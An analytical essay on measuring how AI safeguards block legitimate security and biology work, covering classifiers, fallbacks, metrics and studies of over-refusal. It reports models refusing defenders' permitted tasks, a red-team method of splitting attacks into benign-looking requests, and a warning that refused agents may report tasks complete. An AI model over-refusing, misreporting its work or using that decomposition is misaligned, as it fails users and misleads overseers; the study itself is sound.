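# Measuring what AI safeguards cost legitimate professional work

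## What AI safeguards block and why legitimate work is caught

AI safeguards are measures that stop or weaken an AI system's help with requests its maker judges dangerous. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use safeguards against misuse such as breaking into computer networks and making biological weapons. But the people who work to prevent these harms use the same materials. A hospital's security analyst takes apart malware written by criminals, and a vaccine researcher may have to grow the pathogen. So the safeguards also interrupt lawful work, which delays professionals or leaves them with a weaker answer or an abandoned task. Measuring these effects requires first knowing what the safeguards do and which of their blocks are mistakes.

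Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published enough about its safeguards for an outsider to trace how they handle a request. In June 2026 it released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for the general public, with safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It describes Mythos 5 as the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted defenders.

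### The path of a request

A refusal, in the narrow sense, is a model itself declining a request, as its developers trained it to do. Refusals seem to account for little of the legitimate work blocked on Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, includes a test with the outer filters switched off. Of the requests that touched a sensitive subject but deserved an answer, the model declined none through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The prompts span sixteen policy areas and are not a sample of professional security work, so a security tester might be refused more often.

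Most interruptions probably come from classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and decide whether to block them. Fable 5.1 uses two stages for cybersecurity. First, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) across all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated conversation, and the final decision combines its verdict with the probe's. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including typed messages, files, search results and stored memory. An analyst who asks an innocent question about a folder can therefore trigger a block because of a file inside it.

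When a safeguard blocks a request, a less capable model usually answers as a fallback. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, and the user is notified. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the work. Programmers who use the model through the API get no fallback unless they configure one.

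Anthropic also blocks high-risk security work that has legitimate defensive uses by default on its Opus and Sonnet models. A professional who is switched from Fable to Opus, the weaker model, can therefore be blocked again.

Professionals whose legitimate work is blocked can apply to an access programme, which gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and only organisations can apply. Specialized Access is for teams that test power grids, interbank transfers and similar infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

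### Why a defender's request reads like an attacker's

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. One typical question is how a given persistence mechanism works. These mechanisms let an intruder stay inside a machine, for instance after a restart. A defender needs the answer to remove the intruder, but an attacker trying to stay inside would ask in the same words. The study found that models systematically refuse legitimate requests containing security-sensitive terms. Denial rates were highest for system hardening, malware analysis and vulnerability assessment, which are among a defender's most essential tasks.

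Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Legitimate and malicious requests differ in who is asking and with what permission, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either. An attacker can claim to have authorisation or split a task into harmless-looking pieces. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards and reported eleven possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), always with a weaker model's help. To stop this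 method completely, a company would have to block the individual requests, which defenders also make routinely in their work.

Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, reports that Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that Fable's filter seems to react to keywords, so that even a request for secure code sets it off. That is hard to reconcile with a small anonymous test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, in which all fifteen exam questions on computer security went through. Fifteen questions are few, and exam questions look little like working code, but a filter that reacted only to keywords should have caught some of them.

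### Four categories and a safety margin

After Fable 5's relaunch in July 2026, Anthropic published the policy that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to follow. The policy sorts requests by how much answering them would help an attacker compared with a defender.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | A penetration test: attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses | Block for general users |
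| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Analysing logs, the records of what happened on a system | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the same methods serve both protection and attack. The label would also fit some prohibited techniques. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of these, such as evading detection software, but prohibits them because they are so common in real attacks.

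The safety margin explains the low-risk row. A classifier blocks requests that look more dangerous than a set threshold. If the company set that threshold exactly where danger begins, harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are would get through. So the company sets it lower and also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifiers trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", and that the company made the band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may get a user past the threshold but only as far as the near-harmless requests in the band.

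The categories are less firm than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the public model may now search for software vulnerabilities, but not by scanning compiled programs. The July policy lists taking malware apart as benign. Yet an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns ordinary users that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and advises professionals whose work is blocked to apply for special access. Blocking a malware analyst is therefore an error under the July policy, but may be intended under the October document.

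### Errors and intended blocks

Suppose someone has broken into a company's server. The next morning, an analyst pastes the server logs into Fable 5 and asks which account the intruder used, and the classifier fires. Log analysis is on the benign list, so this is a false positive, meaning an intervention on a request that the safeguard's own policy is meant to allow. A penetration tester with the company's written permission then asks for help exploiting the flaw the intruder used, to check that the repair holds. The classifier fires again, this time as Anthropic intends. The tester's request was lawful, and the tester has lost at least as much time as the analyst, but a count of false positives leaves this case out because it is an intended block of legitimate work.

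A company could eliminate false positives and still block a penetration tester's legitimate work if its safeguards are meant to block all penetration testing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. It still blocks penetration testing and most biology research.

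The user often cannot tell which of the two has happened. The security researcher Graham Helton received an error message from Anthropic's coding tool that read, in part, that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy" (Helton, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). In the anonymous test, a school question about natural selection in giraffes produced an error with the same phrase.

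Published totals can also combine genuine blocks with false positives. Anthropic announced at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including genuine blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and gives little information about the false positive rate.

Whether a block counts as a false positive depends on the policy used to judge it. In the anonymous test, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions, including all fifteen on high-school biology, but blocked none on mathematics or philosophy. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the biology blocks were intended under the rule then in force. The test counts them as errors, as most people would, and Anthropic itself later called such cases false positives. Anyone comparing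 two false-positive figures needs to ask which policy was used to count each one.

### Why a small error rate stops so much harmless work

Two measures of a classifier's mistakes can make the same system look very different. The false positive rate is the share of policy-compliant requests that the classifier blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that violate the policy.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are malicious, and we assume for now that the policy permits all the others. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

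- Malicious requests blocked: 99% of 100, or 99.
- Harmless requests blocked: 0.5% of 999,900, or about 5,000.
- Precision: 99 out of about 5,100 blocks, or just under 2%.

When few requests are malicious, most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if its false positive rate is only 0.5%. Suppose a classifier screens a million requests and blocks 99% of the malicious ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the base rate of malicious requests is 100 in a million, it blocks 99 of them along with about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of its blocks are wrong. The false positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.01%, for half the blocks to be correct. If 10,000 of the million were malicious, the same classifier would block 9,900 of them along with 4,950 harmless requests, and its precision would be 67%.

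If 2,000 of the harmless requests are authorised penetration tests and the policy blocks them all, the number of legitimate requests stopped rises by 40%, to about 7,000. The false positive rate stays at 0.5%, because the tests no longer count among the requests the policy is meant to allow. If the company counts the tests as correct blocks, precision rises from 2% to 30%, even though the safeguard now stops more lawful users. If it counts only blocks of malicious requests as correct, precision falls to 1.4%.

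### The case for accepting the errors

Anthropic knew that its broad safeguards would frustrate legitimate biology users, and it accepted this because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Missing a single request that helps somebody build a weapon may do more harm than wrongly blocking any number of legitimate ones.

The arithmetic supports this, at least for the worst harms. In the example above, the safeguard interrupts about fifty harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. If each interruption takes fifteen minutes of a professional's time, professionals lose about twelve and a half hours for each malicious request stopped, and preventing a serious attack is worth far more than that.

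Still, the average makes the last part of the safety margin look more worthwhile than it is. Suppose a narrower setting would have caught 98 of the 100 malicious requests and wrongly blocked only 1,000 others. Widening it to the setting above would catch one more malicious request but cause about 4,000 more interruptions, or a thousand lost hours. That is a small loss for stopping a biological weapon. It may not be for stopping routine malware, particularly if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier against the technique, and acknowledged that this meant flagging more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The comparison should count only the harm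 a block prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm the request might do.

Anthropic also argues that holding Fable 5 back until its biology classifier was precise would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. On this view, a biologist whom the system sends to an Opus model loses nothing, because she would have been using Opus anyway. I think this is fair for a question that can wait. The argument is weaker for a task that breaks off halfway, and weaker still for people working against an intruder in real time, as responders at the AI company Hugging Face were when they met refusals. The harm from an interruption depends on whose work stops and when, so the fifteen minutes in the example won't fit every case.

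## What to count: definitions and formulas

After the classifier fires, the analyst who pasted server logs into Fable 5 still has to find out which account the intruder used. She can do this in several ways, and each hinders her work differently, so no single metric covers them all.

She may rephrase the question. Anthropic tells users that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* gives a rough idea of how much. In its tests, removing claims of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team", from prompts cut the refusal rate on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. The minutes she spends rephrasing count as added time to finish the task. If she instead appeals or applies to an access programme, the added time is how long the company takes to decide. If she accepts the fallback model's answer, she may lose no time, but the answer may be worse, so the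 measure is its quality.

She may also ask another AI system. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations, switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Or she may read the logs by hand. The workaround rate counts both. If she gives up, the abandonment rate counts the task. If the intruder is still in the server, any of these delays may lengthen the time it takes to contain the incident.

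An AI agent working alone has fewer ways to respond to a refusal than a person does. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that when a model refuses to help an agent, the agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. Nobody would have complained or walked away, so only a check of the finished work would reveal the loss.

In the table below, a direct metric measures lost time, unfinished work or a worse result. A proxy measures something that often accompanies these losses but can also occur without them.

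| Metric | Formula | Data needed | Direct or proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Requests with an intervention ÷ all requests; likewise for sessions, users, or users in one occupation | Safeguard logs; users' occupations | Proxy |
| Added time to finish a task | Finishing time with the safeguard − finishing time without it, at the median and the 95th percentile | Start and end times of comparable tasks under both conditions | Direct |
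| Added time to contain an incident | Time from detection to containment − the time it would have taken without interventions | Incident timeline; an estimate of the baseline | Direct, if the baseline is sound |
| Excess abandonment | Share of interrupted tasks that nobody finishes − the same share among comparable uninterrupted tasks | The outcome of each task | Direct; a proxy if the log shows only that the user left |
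| Workaround rate | Interrupted tasks that continue on another model, on another tool or by hand ÷ all interrupted tasks | Users' reports, or an employer's records across tools | Proxy |
| Quality lost in fallback | Average score of the stronger model − average score of the fallback, on the same tasks | Answers from both models; graders who do not know which is which | Direct |
| Time to appeal | Time from appeal to decision, at the median and the 95th percentile | Appeal records, including open cases | Direct for the wait |
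| Share of appeals upheld | Appeals decided in the user's favour ÷ all appeals decided | Appeal records | Proxy |
| Concentration | Interventions on the most-interrupted 1% of users ÷ all interventions | Safeguard logs linked by user | Proxy |

### How often safeguards intervene

The intervention rate is the easiest of these to compute, but it depends heavily on the denominator. An analyst who gets through on her fourth attempt has had three requests with an intervention but only one session with any. Sessions also need a definition. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, a standard industry convention. By that rule, an analyst who stops at noon and returns to the problem at two has had two sessions, the first of which looks abandoned while the second may look trouble-free.

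Counting affected users gives a much higher percentage than counting affected sessions. If safeguards intervene in 0.4% of sessions, and the risk is the same and independent for each session, someone with 20 sessions a month has about an 8% chance of at least one intervention that month. If safeguards intervene in 20% of sessions in that person's line of work, the chance is about 99%.

A breakdown by occupation would be the most informative, but it is also the hardest to produce, because a company may not know what its users do for a living. It could use the occupations that people verify when they join an access programme, though that leaves out everyone who never applied. It could also survey a sample of users, or sort conversations by task. Sorting by task would also show differences within a job, since safeguards can treat its tasks very differently. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found a refusal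 rate of 12.2% across all its prompts, but 43.8% for system hardening and zero for log analysis.

The numerator should also separate requests that fall back to a weaker model from requests that get no answer, because a user who gets a weaker answer usually loses less than one who gets none. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes both outcomes for high-risk requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* sorts refusals into flat denials, denials with an explanation or a deflection, and generic guidance that avoids useful detail, but pools all three in its headline rate.

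Outsiders can count only the safeguard effects they can see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to make visible a set of previously hidden Fable 5 safeguards on frontier AI model development. Until then, a developer who received a worse answer could not tell that a safeguard was the cause.

Concentration is the share of all interventions that falls on the 1% of users who encounter the most. It would be 1% if everyone encountered the same number. A high figure may mean that a few professionals face most of the interventions, or that a few people keep retrying requests that the company rightly blocks. To tell these apart, the company has to compute concentration for legitimate work alone.

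### Lost time

Nobody can observe the added time for a single task, because the analyst either met the block or did not. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) examines this problem in studies of the time that AI saves, and most of its reasoning also applies to the time that safeguards add. A study that randomly assigns tasks to two conditions can measure the average difference between them and the spread of finishing times in each, but not which tasks sped up or slowed down. Lijo reanalysed a randomised experiment by the research group METR on 246 programming tasks and found that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

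The difference between two medians is not the same as the median delay. If the median finishing time rose from 20 to 24 minutes, a company can report that increase, but it can't conclude that the typical task was delayed by four minutes, since some tasks may have been delayed by an hour and others not at all.

To express the effect as a percentage, one can compare the total hours under each condition or work out a typical ratio, in which a short task counts as much as a long one. On METR's data, the slowdown from using AI is 24% by the first method and 19% by the second. Lijo prefers comparing totals because it gives the share of hours gained or lost, which is what a manager wants to know.

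The 95th percentile belongs in the report because an extra check tends to delay only a minority of cases. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a ransomware detector that sent 31% of cases to a language model for review. Adding this review raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds and the 95th percentile from 0.2 to 22.8 seconds.

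Abandoned tasks have no finishing time. If a company leaves them out, a safeguard that leads people to abandon their longest tasks can appear to make work faster. The simplest remedy is to rank every unfinished task as slower than every finished one. The company can then usually still compute the median. If the 95th percentile falls among the unfinished tasks, the company should say so.

Containing an incident means stopping the intruder from doing further damage, for example by isolating a server and closing the stolen accounts. The delay in containment can differ from the total time that analysts lose. If one responder loses half an hour decoding a script while a colleague cuts off the server, containment is not delayed. If the whole team needs to know what the script does before it can act, containment comes half an hour later, and the intruder has that time to copy more data.

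Measuring how much safeguards delay incident response requires a timeline of when the team detected the intrusion, when each block occurred, which steps depended on the blocked answer, and when the team contained the intrusion. The baseline is uncertain because incidents differ and responders can only estimate how fast they would have been without the blocks. Staged intrusions in which some teams use the safeguarded model and others use an unrestricted one would give a more reliable estimate, but under less realistic conditions.

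### Abandoned work and workarounds

A user who leaves after a block may have given up, or may have got what they needed from the fallback. Search companies face the same problem, since a person who clicks on nothing may have read the answer on the results page. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, trained judges reviewed recordings of search sessions and found that 53.2% of 1,895 queries without a click had succeeded, while 6.5% of 5,009 queries with a click had failed. The study deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these are not rates for search in general, but they are enough to rule out treating every departure as a failure.

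A long conversation doesn't prove success either. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that asked users how their conversations with language models had turned out, one participant went through 16 follow-up exchanges and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript indicated a failure, but the participant noted that about a tenth of the answers had been inaccurate.

Even an accurate count of unfinished tasks overstates a safeguard's effect, because people leave some tasks unfinished anyway, so the formula subtracts the rate among comparable uninterrupted tasks. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows how large this correction can be. He compared conversations in which a chatbot refused a prompt with others in which it answered a nearly identical one. After adjusting for the prompt's content and riskiness, he estimated how much less likely users were to send another message after a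 refusal. For Koala-13b, the raw gap between refused and answered conversations was 21 percentage points. After adjustment it was 3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whether or not the model refuses.

For other models, refusals did reduce the share of users who continued, by between 3 and 17 percentage points in about half of the cases that Kireyev could measure precisely. The effect also depended on who was asking. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the share by 7.6 points among general users but by 2.9 in a set of conversations chosen for their risky prompts, so one company's figure is a poor guide to another's.

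For professional work, these results are useful mainly for their method. The data come from older models on public research platforms, whose users were often enthusiasts and testers, and sending another message doesn't show that a user finished a task. In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5, users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, though the difference was within the margin of error. Kireyev found that 41% of the messages they sent after a refusal were empty, which makes the model try again, and most of the others repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would treat these retries as a good sign. The method also works only if the safeguard is inconsistent, because a classifier that blocked the same prompt every time would leave no unblocked responses for comparison.

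The workaround rate has the same gap. A company can see a user retry or accept the fallback, but not open a competitor's model or a text editor. Her employer may be able to see this if it keeps records across tools. Even a complete count is only a proxy for the burden on users, because one workaround can take ten seconds and another all afternoon, so the rate needs to be read together with the added time.

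### Weaker answers and appeals

The quality lost in fallback must be measured on the kinds of tasks that safeguards interrupt, since a general benchmark would understate it. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 because it is less capable in biology than Fable 5, so the gap between the models is likely to be widest on the questions that trigger the switch. The test also needs Fable 5's answers to requests that its safeguards block, and only Anthropic, or a partner it trusts with a version without safeguards, can produce those.

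Time and quality have to be read side by side, since a user can save time simply by accepting a worse answer. Lijo combines them in a break-even figure. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more errors per hundred tasks, it pays only as long as an error costs less than 600 minutes to put right:

- Break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task = 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes.

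Suppose those figures apply when an analyst takes the fallback's answer about the server logs instead of reading them by hand. For a routine review, she should probably take the answer. If a mistake would leave the intruder's account open, the harm could easily outweigh ten hours of lost work, and she should read the logs.

Users also need to know that a switch has happened, because their trust in the model determines how carefully they check its answers. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs for errors. The true error rate was 30%, and the reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told this. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People would likely also check less, though perhaps not by as much.

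For appeals, the waiting time is easy to interpret if the company includes cases that are still open. If it counts only closed ones, a backlog of hard cases makes the wait look shorter. The share of appeals upheld is much harder to interpret. A high share may mean the safeguard makes many mistakes, or that only people with an obvious case bother to appeal. A low share may mean the blocks are correct under the policy. The penetration tester with written permission could lose her appeal for that reason, and her lost afternoon would then count as evidence that the safeguard works well. The number of appeals per thousand interventions should appear next to the share upheld, to show how many people the figure describes.

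### An invented example: one month of sessions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company handles 10 million sessions in a month, of which 100,000 are legitimate security work. Its safeguards intervene in 20% of the security sessions and 0.2% of the others.

- Security sessions interrupted: 20% of 100,000, or 20,000.
- Other sessions interrupted: 0.2% of 9,900,000, or 19,800.
- Headline intervention rate: 39,800 out of 10 million, or 0.4%.

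Security work accounts for 1% of the sessions and about half of the interventions. The company follows up on the 20,000 interrupted security sessions and finds three outcomes.

| Outcome | Sessions | Time lost in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 12,000 | 4 minutes | 800 hours |
| Long delay | 5,000 | 30 minutes | 2,500 hours |
| Abandoned | 3,000 | No finishing time | 3,000 unfinished tasks |

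Safeguards cause security professionals to lose 3,300 hours and leave 3,000 tasks unfinished. A quarter of the interruptions account for three quarters of the lost hours.

The company could describe the same month in several accurate ways. Across all security sessions, the median time lost is zero, because four out of five had no intervention, and the 95th percentile is 30 minutes. Among interrupted sessions, the median is 4 minutes and the session at the 95th percentile is an abandoned task. If the company halved the interventions in ordinary sessions and changed nothing else, its headline rate would drop from 0.4% to 0.3%, but security professionals would lose as many hours as before.

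Governments turn lost time into money when they estimate the burden of the paperwork they require. The UK government multiplies an hourly labour cost by the time an activity takes, the number of people affected and how often they have to do it. At a hypothetical labour cost of $80 an hour, the 3,300 hours come to $264,000. That sum excludes the unfinished tasks, which need a separate line because their value depends on what the work was for.

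The UK government's *Technical annex* (2026) also leaves out changes in behaviour, including what it calls a "cooling effect". For AI safeguards, the equivalent is the work that professionals stop bringing to the model. One participant in *MonitrLLM*, frustrated by poor answers, "just resorted to simple tasks" that ChatGPT could do well. If enough security analysts react to blocks in the same way, the intervention rate and the recorded hours both fall, even though the analysts are getting less help.

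### Weighing a miss against a wrong block

A company that knows what a wrong block costs can use the figure to decide how readily its safeguard should fire. The standard rule is in Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of answering a harmful request (a miss) and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Then:

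- Block if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*.
- The threshold, where the two sides are equal, is *p* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*).

A threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the ratio can be calculated from the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of serious cancer is above 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks requests when the risk of harm is above 0.1% treats a miss as 999 times worse than a wrong block. If a miss would be bad enough, it can therefore be right to block a request that is almost certainly harmless, which is the reasoning behind a safety margin.

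The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten leaves its ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and might decline the biopsy. A classifier's scores can likewise rank requests well but be wrong as probabilities.

*p* also has to be the probability that a request causes harm, not the probability that it breaks a company's policy. A request for help with an authorised penetration test almost certainly breaks the policy but very probably does no harm. If the company uses the probability of a policy violation as *p*, (1 − *p*) is close to zero and the calculation counts almost none of the tester's lost time.

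*B* varies widely between users and between hours. If a miss would do harm equivalent to losing 1,000 hours of work, and a request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the expected harm from answering is equivalent to losing 5 hours of work.

- For a student who loses 15 minutes, the expected cost of blocking is about a quarter of an hour, so the safeguard should block.
- For a responder whose delay lets an intruder do damage worth 10 hours, the expected cost of blocking is almost 10 hours, so it should answer.

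In practice, the safeguard cannot identify who is asking, so a company can safely vary the safeguard's threshold only according to facts it can check, such as whether the account belongs to a vetted incident-response team.

Published versions of the rule often assume that this problem does not arise. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), on filters that keep planted documents away from AI systems, assumes that costs depend on where the filter operates and not on the individual document. That assumption is hard to defend for a general chatbot, where the student and the responder use the same product. The paper usefully adds a third cost, for sending a case to review. Total cost is then the sum of misses, wrong blocks and reviews, each multiplied by its own unit cost. If reviews had no cost, the policy with the lowest total would be to send everything to a reviewer, and a responder waiting in that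 queue would be no better off. The paper leaves the cost ratio between a miss and a wrong block to whoever governs the system, and tries values from 1 to 20.

### What the user would otherwise have done

Every figure so far compares what happened with a hypothetical alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine whether the result is a loss or a gain. Suppose the analyst's question about the logs would take 10 minutes with Fable 5 unblocked, takes 14 with the fallback and would take 40 by hand. The block delayed her by 4 minutes compared with using an unblocked Fable 5, but she still finished 26 minutes sooner than she would have without AI.

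Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. The baseline for deciding how strict a safeguard should be is the same model without that safeguard, and the baseline for deciding whether to release a model with strict safeguards or hold it back is a world without the model. Anthropic's argument against delaying Fable 5 uses the second baseline, which is why the biologist sent to Opus seems to lose nothing. But nobody can misuse Fable 5 in a world without it either, so under that baseline the safeguards don't count as preventing harm. Counting prevented harm under the first baseline and the biologist's zero loss under the second would make almost any safeguard look worthwhile.

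Elkan found the same kind of mistake in a widely used bank loan dataset. Its cost table assigned a cost to refusing a customer who would have repaid, but none to refusing one who would have defaulted. Yet the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The table counted both missed profit and lost principal as costs, but measured them from different starting points.

The counterfactual also changes the totals for the invented month. Users abandoned 3,000 (15%) of the 20,000 interrupted security sessions. If users abandon 10% of comparable tasks without any interruption, 2,000 of those would have been abandoned anyway, and the safeguard caused the other 1,000. And if the 5,000 people who lost half an hour would otherwise have spent 20 minutes correcting a mistake in the unblocked model's answer, each lost only 10 minutes to the safeguard, and the total falls from 3,300 hours to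 about 1,630. *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'* makes a similar deduction for paperwork. It classes work that a business would do without the law as "business as usual" and counts only the rest as a burden.

The most reliable way to estimate the baseline is to switch a safeguard off for a random share of cases and compare them with the rest. For the riskiest requests, this means deliberately answering what the policy would refuse, which Kireyev describes as an ethical burden. A business that rents access to a model may also be unable to switch the safeguard off. Asking professionals how long the work would otherwise have taken is easier but much less reliable. Programmers in METR's experiment misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

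## Tests on requests known to be legitimate

The simplest way to estimate how often safeguards stop legitimate work is to send a model requests it ought to answer and count the refusals. Anyone with an account can do this, without a company's logs or a second copy of the model with looser safeguards. The result is an intervention rate for legitimate requests alone, and its accuracy depends on how well the requests are chosen and refusals are recognised.

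Early tests used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, and OR-Bench, which came later, has 80,000. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench covered 32 models, and the more safety-aligned ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Both tests help to compare models, but such prompts aren't typical of most professionals' work, so the scores don't show how often refusals would interrupt it.

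### Questions from a cyber-defence competition

Security researchers at Scale AI, a US company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published *Defensive Refusal Bias* in March 2026. The paper used 2,390 prompts from the student competition, all from students under attack. The competition had authorised the students' work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but it varied widely by task.

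| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points before an attacker finds them) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

All three models date from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, but this vocabulary can't explain most of the refusals. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained such words, and that roughly 36 of the 291 refusals were of such prompts. The researchers also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Predictions based on attack words and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance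 and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83.

Students who said they were authorised were refused more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or something similar, and 11.6% for the others. It was 50% for prompts that contained both a claim of authorisation and attack vocabulary, though by the same arithmetic that figure is based on about ten prompts.

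Students who mentioned authorisation may just have been asking for riskier things. The drop to 13.7% when a language model rewrote prompts to remove the claim is better evidence, but the researchers describe rewriting prompts that the models had already refused. If they retested only those prompts, part of the drop may be due to chance, because a model sometimes answers a prompt it refused the first time. Resending the original prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

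*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way, but it gives no figure for this.

None of these results shows whether refusals weakened anyone's defence. The researchers planned to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but no result appears in the paper, the conference abstract of *Defensive Refusal Bias* or Campbell's summary. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a losing team probably has more malware to ask about.

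### Recognising a refusal

The 12.2% also depends on how the researchers identified refusals. They counted any reply that contained a listed phrase, such as "I can't help". Some of the phrases are normal in a good answer. For example, a reply that calls a file "potentially malicious" would count as a refusal, which could inflate the rate for malware analysis in particular. The search could also miss refusals, including vague advice, which the researchers meant to count but which none of their listed phrases would reliably find. Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, with weakened answers still to be added.

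To check the search, three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand. It agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time and found more refusals than they did, 50% against 35%. Those figures are enough to reconstruct the errors:

- Of the 100 replies that the search counted as refusals, 65 were refusals and 35 were not.
- Of the 100 replies that it counted as answers, 95 were answers and 5 were refusals.

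The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. They call the 200 replies a random sample. If the search flags 12.2% of all replies, a random sample of 200 would contain about 24 flagged replies, not 100. The even split suggests that they drew half the sample from flagged replies and half from the rest. In that case, the errors nearly cancel across the full set:

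- Refusals among flagged replies: 65% of 12.2%, or 7.9% of all replies.
- Refusals among the other replies: 5% of 87.8%, or 4.4% of all replies.
- Estimated true refusal rate: 12.3%.

The overall rate would then be about right, even though a third of the replies counted as refusals were not refusals. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed refusals. The errors may not cancel within each task, so the 34.3% for malware analysis could be too high and the zero for log analysis too low.

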